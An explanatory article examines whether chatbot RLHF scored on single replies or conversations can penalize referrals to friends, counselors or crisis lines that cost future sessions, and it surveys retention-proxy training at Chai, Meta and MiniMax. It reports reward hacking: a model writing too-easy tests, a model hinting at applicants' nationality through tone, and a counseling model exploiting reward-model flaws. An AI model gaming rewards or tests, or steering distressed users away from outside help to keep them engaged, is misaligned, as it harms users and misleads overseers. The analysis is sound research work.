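# Can chatbot training on single conversations penalize referrals that cost future sessions?

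## How chatbots are trained, and where the reward stops

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time. A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment in a large body of text, then trains it to give better replies. A standard method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a second program learns from those comparisons how to score replies, and the developer uses the scores to train the model. This stage affects how a chatbot responds to people with personal problems, including how often it refers them to someone else.

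Suppose a user who has just been through a breakup writes to a chatbot every night. One night, the chatbot can offer some sympathy and then either suggest calling a friend and seeing a counselor, or ask an open-ended question that keeps the user chatting. If it makes the suggestion, the user calls the friend, books the counselor and opens the chatbot twice in the following month, instead of the twenty times that would have followed the question. The company loses eighteen sessions. If training scores only one reply or one conversation at a time, can those lost sessions change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how likely each reply is)?

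A referral is a reply that directs the user to another person or service, such as a friend, a relative, a professional or a crisis line, for help the chatbot could have kept giving. A session is one sitting in which a user talks with the chatbot. Retention is whether, or how often, a user returns for later sessions within a stated period, such as 7 or 30 days. The eighteen lost sessions are an assumption for now. A user who got good advice may trust the product more and return with other problems, in which case the referral benefited the company.

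### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing its InstructGPT models, describes three training steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, and the developers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply to a prompt a single score. Finally, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model, not a person, scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop of prompt, reply, rating and update for ChatGPT.

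The reward model gets its numbers from a simple assumption about how people choose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual version, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies, r is the score, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores two points higher, a rater prefers it about 88% of the time. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the probabilities.

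The reward model learns about referrals only from comparisons. If raters who see the two breakup replies side by side tend to prefer the one that mentions the counselor, the reward model will score such replies higher, whether or not users then stay away for a month. The raters see the prompt and the replies, but no record of whether users came back. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the signal still comes from the raters' choices.

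An episode is the stretch of interaction whose rewards a developer uses together in one training update. In the InstructGPT work, which called its setup a "bandit environment", each episode began with a random customer prompt and ended once the model had replied and the reward model had scored the reply. The developers kept user IDs to cap each user at 200 prompts and to keep training users out of the test data, but the reward did not depend on who the user was or whether that user ever wrote again. Liu and colleagues report that many RLHF methods make the same simplification and treat prompts as independent of one another, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an episode of one prompt and one whole reply as common in the literature.

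### The update

The algorithm that turns scores into new weights is, in most of these systems, some form of policy gradient. Its core fits on one line:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(y|x) · ( R(x,y) − b(x) ) ]

J is the average reward that the model earns over its training prompts, and ∇J is the direction to move the weights to raise J fastest. E stands for an average over prompts and the model's replies to them. x is the prompt, including any conversation so far, and y is the reply. π(y|x) is the probability that the model, or "policy", writes y when given x, so ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make that reply more likely. R(x,y) is the reward for the reply, and b(x) is a baseline, roughly the reward that a typical reply to the prompt would earn. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the gap.

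Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one of several ways to set the baseline. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and their average reward serves as b(x). Suppose the model writes four replies to the breakup message, with invented scores. Two suggest a counselor and score 0.8 and 0.6, and two continue the conversation and score 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.55, so the gaps are +0.25, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.25, and the update makes both referrals more likely and the other two replies less likely. The standard form of GRPO also divides each gap by the spread of the scores in the group, which changes the size of each adjustment but not its direction.

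Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a baseline which depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. This is because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so an equal push on every reply cancels out. If a user was going to leave next week whatever the chatbot wrote, that loss lowers the reward for every reply to the prompt equally and cancels out, even if the reward counts it. Only differences in reward between replies to the same prompt can change the weights. The model also has to write a referral sometimes for this comparison to happen. If none of the four replies mentions a counselor, that prompt gives no direct evidence for or against mentioning one.

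Most RLHF systems penalize a model for drifting too far from its version before this stage. A model that already refers people often will therefore tend to keep doing so unless the reward for changing outweighs the penalty. According to Lambert, developers who train models on reasoning problems have been turning the penalty down or off, so it can't be relied on to preserve referrals in every system.

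In the breakup example, the eighteen lost sessions didn't change any of the four scores. They came after the update, or at least outside it. But the formula works the same way however R was determined.

### Three lengths of time

Much of the disagreement about chatbots and retention comes from confusing three things: how much text the model writes in a training episode, how far into the future outcomes count toward the reward, and how long a period the company uses to judge its product.

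The length of the text is the easiest to observe. The text may be one 200-word reply or a 30-turn practice conversation with a simulated user. People who call training "single-turn" or "multi-turn" usually mean this length.

The training horizon is how far into the future consequences count toward the reward. It need not match the length of the text. A developer could score one short reply by whether the user came back within seven days, which would give a few seconds of text a horizon of a week. A thirty-turn conversation can be scored entirely on how pleasant it reads, without counting anything that happens afterward.

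Reinforcement learning's standard way to weigh future rewards is the discount factor γ. The summed reward over an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ at 1 later rewards count in full. RLHF for language models normally sets γ to 1, as Lambert notes, but the sum still includes only rewards within the episode, which is usually one reply.

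*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with deliberately short horizons, distinguishes how far ahead the optimization reaches from how far ahead the reward reaches. An algorithm with γ set to 0 doesn't optimize for later rewards. It can still produce a model that acts with the future in view if the reward for the present step already includes someone's estimate of what that step will lead to. So even when training optimizes each reply separately, the score for a reply may reflect its expected later effects.

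The company also judges the product over a period of its own, which tends to be the longest of the three. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return "daily, weekly, or monthly", as a sign that the product is useful. In the same post, it says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and mentions pointing people in distress to evidence-based resources, so tracking return rates doesn't prove that anyone at the company wants fewer referrals. Tracking them also doesn't change a model's weights by itself. Someone has to include return rates in the reward or use them to choose between models.

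In *Position*, a conference paper that calls for chatbots built around users' long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that RLHF relies on preference labels from single sessions, which are cheap to collect. They think retention goals and usage-based pricing also favor replies that please users immediately. They may well be right about flattery, but the effect on referrals is less clear, since a rater may approve of a referral to a counselor even though it lowers retention a week later. The two pressures then conflict, and which one prevails depends on whether the retention figure affects the model's weights at all.

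Even with such a path, credit assignment, which means working out which earlier reply caused a later outcome, remains a problem. The user with the breakup may have had forty replies over three weeks. The counselor came up on the fourth night, and the user stopped writing on the twentieth. Perhaps the counselor helped, or the user found the chatbot repetitive, or the user got over the breakup. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, so training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. They are writing about well-being, but the same difficulty applies to lost sessions, which are also a delayed outcome. Sessions are easier to count than well-being, though, because the company's servers log every visit.

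### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Saying that training gives a model "an incentive" to avoid referrals can mean several things. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish them for systems that can change their own stream of users. An incentive for a behavior is present to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

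"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Some kinds of user are harder to predict than others, so the recommender's accuracy would rise if they left, which creates an incentive to drive them away. A recommender that learns only from the immediate result of each choice never connects its choices with which users remain later, so the incentive stays hidden. Changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive, even if the measure of performance stays the same. In the paper's small test environments, adding an outer loop of selection among learners often had this effect.

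Whether there is an incentive to avoid referrals depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is monthly return visits, the incentive is present as long as referrals reduce those visits. Lost visits create no such incentive when the measure is a reward model's score on a fixed set of old prompts, because nothing the model writes can change which prompts come next. An intermediate case is a company that keeps collecting prompts and ratings from live users. Replies then have some influence on who will be writing the next month, so an incentive may be present. Whether it is hidden or revealed depends on the whole training process, including what happens between one model and the next.

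A chatbot may not pursue an incentive even when its training reveals it. The effect of one referral on later visits could be too small to detect amid the noise, or raters' approval of sensible referrals could outweigh it. Conversely, Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behavior, which can still appear for unrelated reasons. A chatbot that seldom mentions counselors, for example, may have learned that from raters who found such replies cold rather than from any reward for retention.

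### Four views

One view is that sessions lost to a referral cannot affect the model's weights, because the episode ends with the reply or the conversation and the reward depends only on what is in it. Another is that they can, if the reward R(x,y) comes from a retention label, meaning a training label that records the user's later use of the product or stands in for it. A third is that they have their effect outside any single update, when a company compares candidate models on live users, releases the one that people come back to, and trains the next model from it, so that models that refer less can win out over several rounds. The last view is that training that combines rewards from many sessions with the same person would count the lost sessions directly and teach the assistant to avoid the referrals that cause them.

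## The case that single-conversation training cannot count lost sessions

A reply can be worth more or less to a company than the score it earns in training. Its full value is

V(x,y) = R(x,y) + F(x,y)

With x, y and R as before, F is the value to the company of the user's later sessions, in the same units as R. A referral that keeps a user away for a month has a low F. To raise the average of V, a developer would move the weights in this direction:

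∇J_V = E[ ∇ log π(y|x) · ( R(x,y) − b(x) ) ] + E[ ∇ log π(y|x) · ( F(x,y) − c(x) ) ]

The new baseline, c(x), is the average later value of replies to the prompt. Training on single conversations computes the expression with R but not the one with F. If R depends only on the conversation, changing F doesn't affect the model's replies, the reward model's scores or the weight updates, so training is the same whether a lost session costs the company a cent or a thousand dollars.

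Training on more conversations would not help. With enough of them, a weak effect on the reward would become detectable despite the noise, but none of them would contain any information about an effect on F.

### A worked example

The example below is a milder version of the breakup case, with the same choice between a referral and a question that keeps the conversation going. Its scores and session counts are invented. The last column gives each reply's advantage, which is its reward minus the baseline.

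| Reply | Reward | Expected later sessions in 30 days | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.70 | 6 | +0.025 |
| Question | 0.65 | 10 | −0.025 |

If the model is equally likely to write either reply, the baseline is 0.675. The update makes the referral more likely and the question less likely, although the company loses four sessions because of the referral.

Suppose the company did count sessions, at a value of w each. The referral would score 0.70 + 6w and the question 0.65 + 10w, so the question would score higher if w exceeded 0.0125. At 0.02 per session, the totals would be 0.82 and 0.85, the advantages would be −0.015 for the referral and +0.015 for the question, and training would discourage the referral.

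The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model from always making the referral. With a penalty of strength β, the odds of a referral settle at their starting value times exp(gap in reward / β). If β is 0.05, even odds become about 2.7 to 1, so the model refers this user 73% of the time. If the reward also counted future sessions at 0.02 each, that would fall to 35%.

### Who writes the next prompt

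A referral also changes which users supply later prompts. The user who calls a friend writes to the chatbot in 6 later sessions instead of 10, so breakups make up a slightly smaller share of what people ask it. Write d(x) for the share of prompts that are x when a model with given weights is in use. The average reward is then

J = Σₓ d(x) Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y)

and, because both d and π depend on the weights, its gradient has two parts:

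∇J = Σₓ d(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) R(x,y) + Σₓ ∇d(x) Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y)

The ∇π term is the ordinary policy gradient. The ∇d term is how changing the weights affects who writes in and what they write about. A developer who trains on a stored set of prompts treats ∇d as zero.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, make the same split for models that alter the data they learn from. One of their examples is a bank whose scoring rule leads customers to open more credit lines. Ordinary retraining collects fresh data under the current model, treats those data as fixed, and updates the model without the part that describes the shift. In a simple case they work out by hand, this procedure settles on a parameter value twice as large as the best one. They also give a method that estimates the missing part by comparing data from successive releases, but it needs at least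 as many such comparisons as the model has parameters, which is infeasible for a chatbot with billions of weights.

Even if a developer could compute the missing part, they would not be counting lost sessions, because J is an average, not a total. Suppose other users supply 90 prompts with an average reward of 0.60, and the user with the breakup supplies one prompt per session with an average reward of 0.675. Reducing that user's sessions from 10 to 6 lowers the overall average from 0.6075 to about 0.6047. If the other prompts averaged 0.75, losing the same four sessions would raise the overall average from 0.7425 to about 0.7453. The shift in users could therefore count for or against the referral, depending on whether this user's prompts earn more or less than everyone else's. For the number of sessions to matter, the developer would have to add up rewards over sessions or give each session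 a value, as w does above.

### Where the reward ends in practice

Published descriptions of training fit this argument fairly well. In 2025, after a ChatGPT update had turned out too flattering, OpenAI described a training loop in which the model replies to prompts, the replies are rated, and the model is updated based on the ratings. The ratings combine several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The flattering update had added a signal from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are reactions to a reply and don't record whether someone came back the following week. OpenAI ends its list of signals with "and so on", so the account does not rule out a signal about later use.

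Meta's practice is a harder test because the company openly wanted more engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase both how many people engaged with the characters and how much they engaged. Still, the reinforcement learning step optimizes only a single reply, which the model writes after receiving a fixed piece of conversation and the character's description and instructions. The main reward comes from a model that Meta trained on annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Meta also experimented with adding predictions of user behavior to the reward, which would move its training toward retention labels.

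Nie and colleagues say they need reward models because engagement metrics are "non-differentiable", meaning that no one can directly calculate how a small change in the weights would affect them. That is true, but a developer could still train on later use, because a policy gradient works with any source of reward. The single-reply design keeps lost sessions out of the update only if the reward is based solely on the reply and the conversation before it.

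The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how other developers have moved from training on single replies to training on whole conversations. The methods published since still don't include later sessions in the reward. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply partly by simulating what would follow it, but only to the end of the same conversation. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a model talks with a simulated user and earns task rewards for complete conversations. The training process in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) can stop when a customer sends no further messages or when the conversation reaches an outcome such as a resolved problem or a purchase.

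Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, stop each practice conversation after at most five exchanges. Two language models then read the conversation and grade the assistant from 0 to 10, and their average grade is the reward. The five-exchange limit is realistic because it covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Most of a user's activity with a chatbot over a month therefore happens in other conversations, and longer practice conversations would not capture it.

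*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) tests how many future turns a reward for emotional support should cover, and finds that two turns work best. With a longer horizon, later replies and changes in the user's state add noise and make credit assignment less stable. A 30-day horizon would include far more replies and changes in the user's state.

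The closest published case to the breakup example is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Sword Health trained a model for clinical counseling. The main experiments trained the model on one reply at a time, using 10,000 samples of real conversations as prompts. In a further experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the mean score of those replies. The simulation did not cover the following week, when a patient might return or stay away.

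Whether training uses the mean or the sum of reply scores matters for referrals. Suppose a referral scores 0.70 and the user then says goodbye, while the question leads to four replies that score 0.65 each. The referral has the higher mean, 0.70 to 0.65, but the question has the higher sum, 2.60 to 0.70. Training on the sum would teach the model to avoid referrals that end conversations early, even though it counts no later sessions. Baldo and colleagues use the mean, as does *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which rewards an assistant for its average rating across the turns of a simulated conversation.

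### The incentivized episode

Developers can call any stretch of interaction an episode, but doing so doesn't determine which consequences affect the weights. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) therefore separates two meanings. An "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or one user's chat, at the end of which the developer gives a reward. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. It extends as far as an action's consequences can affect the gradients. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because events after the run cannot change any update.

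On this definition, the view that lost sessions cannot count is a claim that the incentivized episode ends with the reply or the conversation. Carlsmith warns against assuming this and gives a test in which an agent can, each day, take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day really is the incentivized episode, the agent will learn to take the 1 point.

Krueger and colleagues ran a version of this test with small simulated agents. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. Agents trained with a plain policy gradient and a discount factor of 0 almost never learned to cooperate. In the breakup example, the question that keeps the user talking is the cooperative choice, because it earns 0.05 less reward now but leads to more sessions later. The referral earns more now, so a short-horizon policy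 gradient favors it.

Carlsmith questions this result because an agent that starts the day in a good position gets more reward than expected, and training may then reinforce whatever habits put it there. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes this effect, since the baseline cancels whatever a good starting position adds to every reply's reward.

Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action brings, again with the discount factor at 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that had cooperated before was more likely both to be in the better position and to cooperate again, so Q-learning associated cooperation with high rewards that it had not caused at that step. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not prove that the incentivized episode is short. The argument about lost sessions depends on the update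 rule, and it is strongest for policy gradients that compare replies to the same prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar result for language models. They prove that, in their model of short-horizon training, an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. They then had a language model write tests for a programming problem, followed by code that had to pass those tests. When training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step, the language model learned to write tests that were too easy. When training optimized each step separately, with the same rewards, it did not, and its code did better on a separate set of good tests. Writing an easy test resembles asking a question that keeps a user talking, because the reward for each comes at a later step.

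### What the argument needs

The argument holds under three conditions:

- **Labels made without knowledge of later use.** Neither the raters nor the reward model may have information about whether users came back after a given kind of reply. A retention label would put F inside R.
- **No selection on later use.** Nobody may choose between trained models, or between saved stages of one model, by how often users return.
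- **A fixed source of prompts.** The model's replies must not affect which prompts it, or its successor, trains on.

The condition on labels can fail even without records of real users. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model rewrite loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. Nationality helped predict the right decision. When the reward for the rewriting step came from having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the reward for rewriting now depended on the later decision. A developer who scored replies by simulating the user's following month would reintroduce F in the same way.

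A single training run on stored prompts, with labels from people who see only the text, can meet all three conditions. Meta's process meets them only in part. The prompts are fixed within a run, but each new version trains on conversations that users had with recent versions. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's users and on prompts from earlier versions' users. Training on the latest prompts did better by 10.6% on their measure of how much active users engage and by 1.6% on how many engage. Meta limits the effect of some shifts in its user base, for instance by capping any one character at 3% of the sampled conversations. It also tests each new version on live users for a week. Later use can therefore influence the model between training runs, through version selection and changing user data, even if no single update counts it.

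### No protection for referrals

When all the conditions hold, the incentive to retain users stays hidden, but that does not protect referrals. If the reward model had scored the referral 0.65 and the question 0.70, the same update would have made referrals rarer, and the four extra sessions would have had no effect on the update. Krueger and colleagues point out that, for systems that can change people's preferences, having no incentive to change them is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Similarly, training on single conversations gives a model no incentive either to retain users or to let them go.

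The update also leaves out how the referral later helps the user. Perhaps the friend and the counselor help, and three weeks later the user is sleeping properly again. That improvement, like the lost sessions, comes after the reward. Training credits the referral only for how a rater or reward model scores it at the time.

A short incentivized episode also doesn't guarantee a model with short-term aims. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, if that goal did equally well in training. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could learn a general tendency to keep people talking because that tendency happened to score well within conversations.

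The counseling experiments show how such a tendency could start. Baldo and colleagues built their reward model from the preferences of clinical psychologists. When they trained a counseling model on the reward model's scores alone, it increasingly asked several questions in one reply and ended with a question that offered two options. Its score on an outside benchmark of mental health support fell from 3.69 at its best to 3.37 at the end of training, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The same kinds of questions appeared when training covered four replies instead of one. These questions invite the patient to keep writing, but the counseling model learned them from flaws in the reward model, and nothing in the training counted return visits.

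## The case that a reward for one conversation can still contain retention

A developer can also deliberately include return visits in the reward without lengthening the episode. The developer can train a network on the company's visit logs to predict whether a user who received a given reply will return, and include that prediction in the score for new replies. The update still covers one reply, but the reward now depends on what users tend to do over the following week. The argument that lost sessions cannot count assumes that labels are made without knowledge of later use, which is not true here.

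### Adding a predicted return

The simplest version adds one term to the usual score:

R(x,y) = rating(x,y) + w · P(user comes back | x,y)

The rating is the ordinary reward model's score, and P is the predicted probability that the user returns within a fixed window, such as seven days. The developer chooses the weight w. Because w multiplies a probability here rather than a number of sessions, its values can't be compared with the weight per session in the earlier example.

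In the breakup case, the referral is rated 0.70 and the question 0.65. Suppose 55% of users return within a week after such a referral and 70% after such a question. The referral then scores 0.70 + 0.55w and the question 0.65 + 0.70w, so the question scores higher when w exceeds one third (0.05/0.15). The last column below gives the share of referrals after training, starting from even odds and with the same penalty for drifting as before (β = 0.05).

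| w | Score of referral | Score of question | Share of referrals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 1/3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 12% |

The preference flips at one third, but any weight above zero makes referrals rarer than they would otherwise be.

In general, the threshold is the referral's lead in rating divided by its shortfall in return probability. If the user has mentioned suicide, raters may score a referral to a crisis line at 0.90 and an open-ended question at 0.20. With the same shortfall of 0.15, w would have to exceed 4.7 for the question to earn the higher reward. A modest retention term would therefore mostly affect referrals that raters regard as optional, such as suggesting a call to a friend after a breakup. If referrals make people return more often, any positive weight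 on retention increases the referral's lead.

When a developer trains on stored prompts, no user reads the new reply, so nobody stays away because of it. The update uses an estimate taken from earlier users. A company might log conversations in March, check in April who came back, and train the model in May. Let Z be 1 if the user returns and 0 if not. If the predictions are right, then

E[ ∇ log π(y|x) · Z ] = E[ ∇ log π(y|x) · P(Z = 1 | x,y) ]

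Training on predictions thus moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as showing each reply to a user and waiting a week to see whether the user returns. It is also less noisy, because a single user either returns or doesn't. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the prediction can reveal an incentive that would stay hidden from a learner scored only on the conversation.

However, the prediction affects training only if it differs between replies, because the baseline cancels whatever is the same for both. A network could predict returns quite well from the conversation so far, which both replies share. If it predicted a 62% chance of return after the referral and 63% after the question, w would have to exceed 5 to reverse the preference. Accuracy in predicting who returns is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the predictions would affect referrals.

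### Stand-ins for a slow label

Most published systems that aim to increase retention train on a signal that can be observed sooner. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe one at Pinterest, which recommends images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Ideally, they would maximize a discounted sum of yes-or-no rewards, one for each recommendation, that record whether the user returns or stays active within a set window. Return labels are sparse and delayed, which makes it hard to tell which recommendations led to a return, so they instead reward behavior within or soon after a session that predicts later visits.

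Chai Research made a similar compromise for chatbots in 2023. Its app lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In a blog post, the company calls retention its "north star metric" and defines it as the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Measuring this could leave users with a bad model for a month, so the company used average conversation length as a proxy.

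In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each one, they knew how many more messages the user sent and whether the user asked the chatbot to redo the reply. For some, they also had a star rating. They turned these records into labels without hiring raters. The continuation label was 1 for replies after which the user kept writing and 0 for the last reply or last few replies in a conversation. The retry label was 0 for any reply that the user asked the chatbot to redo.

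The team then trained small reward models to predict the labels. For each user message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, increased average conversation length by as much as 70% in live tests. A separate 30-day test compared three labels against the same chatbot without a reward model:

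| Label the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The retry label barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as the continuation label did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the retry label may be noise. The chatbot, with 6 billion parameters, was weak by current standards, but the comparison shows that a company can raise retention substantially without making conversations much longer.

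Activity volume can also mislead in the Pinterest data. Wang and colleagues studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behavior that came before an increase to at least three days a week. Clicks and light browsing across many topics at first seemed to be good signs. Both became bad signs once the researchers counted actions per item shown and compared them with the user's own recent habits. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth remained good signs under either method. Longer sessions were also followed by quicker returns, although Wang and colleagues note that this association doesn't show that one caused the other.

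For its general assistant, Meta AI, Meta chose a different stand-in, the heart reaction that users can attach to a reply, partly because it correlated with retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several possible labels, including whether the user comes back the next day. It counts users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first using the assistant. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of being retained. For a user with an even chance of staying, that would mean a rise from 50% to about 52%. The same increase for thumbs-up reactions was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds.

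These figures compare users, not replies to the same message. Han and colleagues controlled for how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and stay longer.

Hearts are also rare, appearing on about 0.1% of replies, so a change of ten percentage points is far larger than any model update could produce. The best result in Meta's live tests raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the heart ratio means the share of replies with a heart, and if hearts cause people to stay, that gain would raise the odds of retention by roughly 0.02% under the regression. Rewarding a label chosen for its link to retention can thus create very little incentive to retain users.

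### From labels to weights

Chai's method chose among candidate replies without changing the chatbot's weights, but this kind of selection can affect what users see as much as retraining would. Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to write a referral or a question, and the reward model always scores the question higher. With four candidates, the user gets a referral only if all four are referrals, which happens one time in sixteen. Irvine and colleagues describe their work as a first step toward reinforcement learning. In a blog post, the company promises a sequel on using reinforcement learning to match best-of-N performance with a single reply, which would move the preference into the weights.

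Han and colleagues took this step with hearts, training a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive one, given up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write four candidates for each prompt, and used the highest-scoring one to update the model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the training mixed separate tasks instead of adding the rewards together as in the formula above. A larger weight on hearts still pulled the model further toward replies that attract them.

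In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 increased heart reactions by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 by 28%. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

This is good evidence for the central claim of this view, that a score computed from text alone can carry users' later behavior into training. But the behavior here is a tap on the reply itself. Han and colleagues say that retention is much harder to model and leave it to future work. They also report no effect of the new models on retention, so their test shows that training can increase the stand-in but not that users came back more often.

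For its AI characters, Meta tried a wider set of labels. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up agreed well with the main reward model about which versions were better. The team nevertheless decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

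- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. A model trained on thumbs-up would learn to give long answers instead of asking.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The share of positive labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A predictor can do well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
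- The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, and too little to the latest reply.

The last two problems limit any label based on user behavior, including a return label, because both arise when the network learns from the conversation instead of the reply. The team was also cautious after an earlier version overfitted its reward models and lost engagement.

The predictions still affected the model's weights in another way, because Meta used them as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for its fine-tuning data. A model writes several replies to a real user's message, and the pipeline keeps the best one if it scores above a threshold. The next version of the model is then trained to imitate the replies that were kept. If a referral is likely to end the conversation, the continuation score lowers its chance of becoming a training example. The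 size of this effect depends on how heavily the continuation score counts relative to the main reward model's score.

That main reward model may also partly reward retention. Meta's annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, so an annotator who prefers the question to the referral may be guessing that the question would keep the user interested. The rating term in the formula excludes retention only if raters judge something else, such as whether the advice is good.

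MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, says it uses reinforcement learning to train its M2-her model on implicit signals from user behavior during sessions, such as how often users regenerate replies and how long they stay engaged. It filters the signals before training, then releases the model and repeats the process. It reports that a session's duration predicts satisfaction better than its number of turns. MiniMax doesn't mention labels for whether users return on a later day. But by its own account, it has put engagement time into the training signal itself, which Meta avoided doing for its characters.

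### What each label does to a referral

None of these papers measures referrals, so their effect on referrals has to come from the definitions of the labels. Suppose that, after the chatbot suggests calling a friend, the user writes "thanks, I'll call her" and leaves. The labels would treat the suggestion as follows:

| Label | Effect on the referral |
|---|---|
| Another message within ten minutes (Nie and colleagues) | Counts as a success, because of the thank-you |
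| Two more messages and no retry (Irvine and colleagues) | Counts as a failure |
| No retry (Irvine and colleagues) | Counts as a success |
| Heart reaction (Han and colleagues) | Probably helps, if the referral is warm |
| Session length (MiniMax) | Probably hurts, because the session ends early |
| Return within a week | Depends on whether users come back less often |

Small details of a label's definition can determine whether a referral is penalized. Under Meta's continuation label, the referral counts as a success because the user sent a thank-you message, and the chatbot's goodbye counts as a failure because the user didn't reply to it. If the user had left without a word, the referral would have counted as a failure. Chai's combined label requires two more messages, so one thank-you isn't enough. That label also had the highest retention in the 30-day test. The retry label came close,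 and it doesn't penalize a response when the user leaves satisfied.

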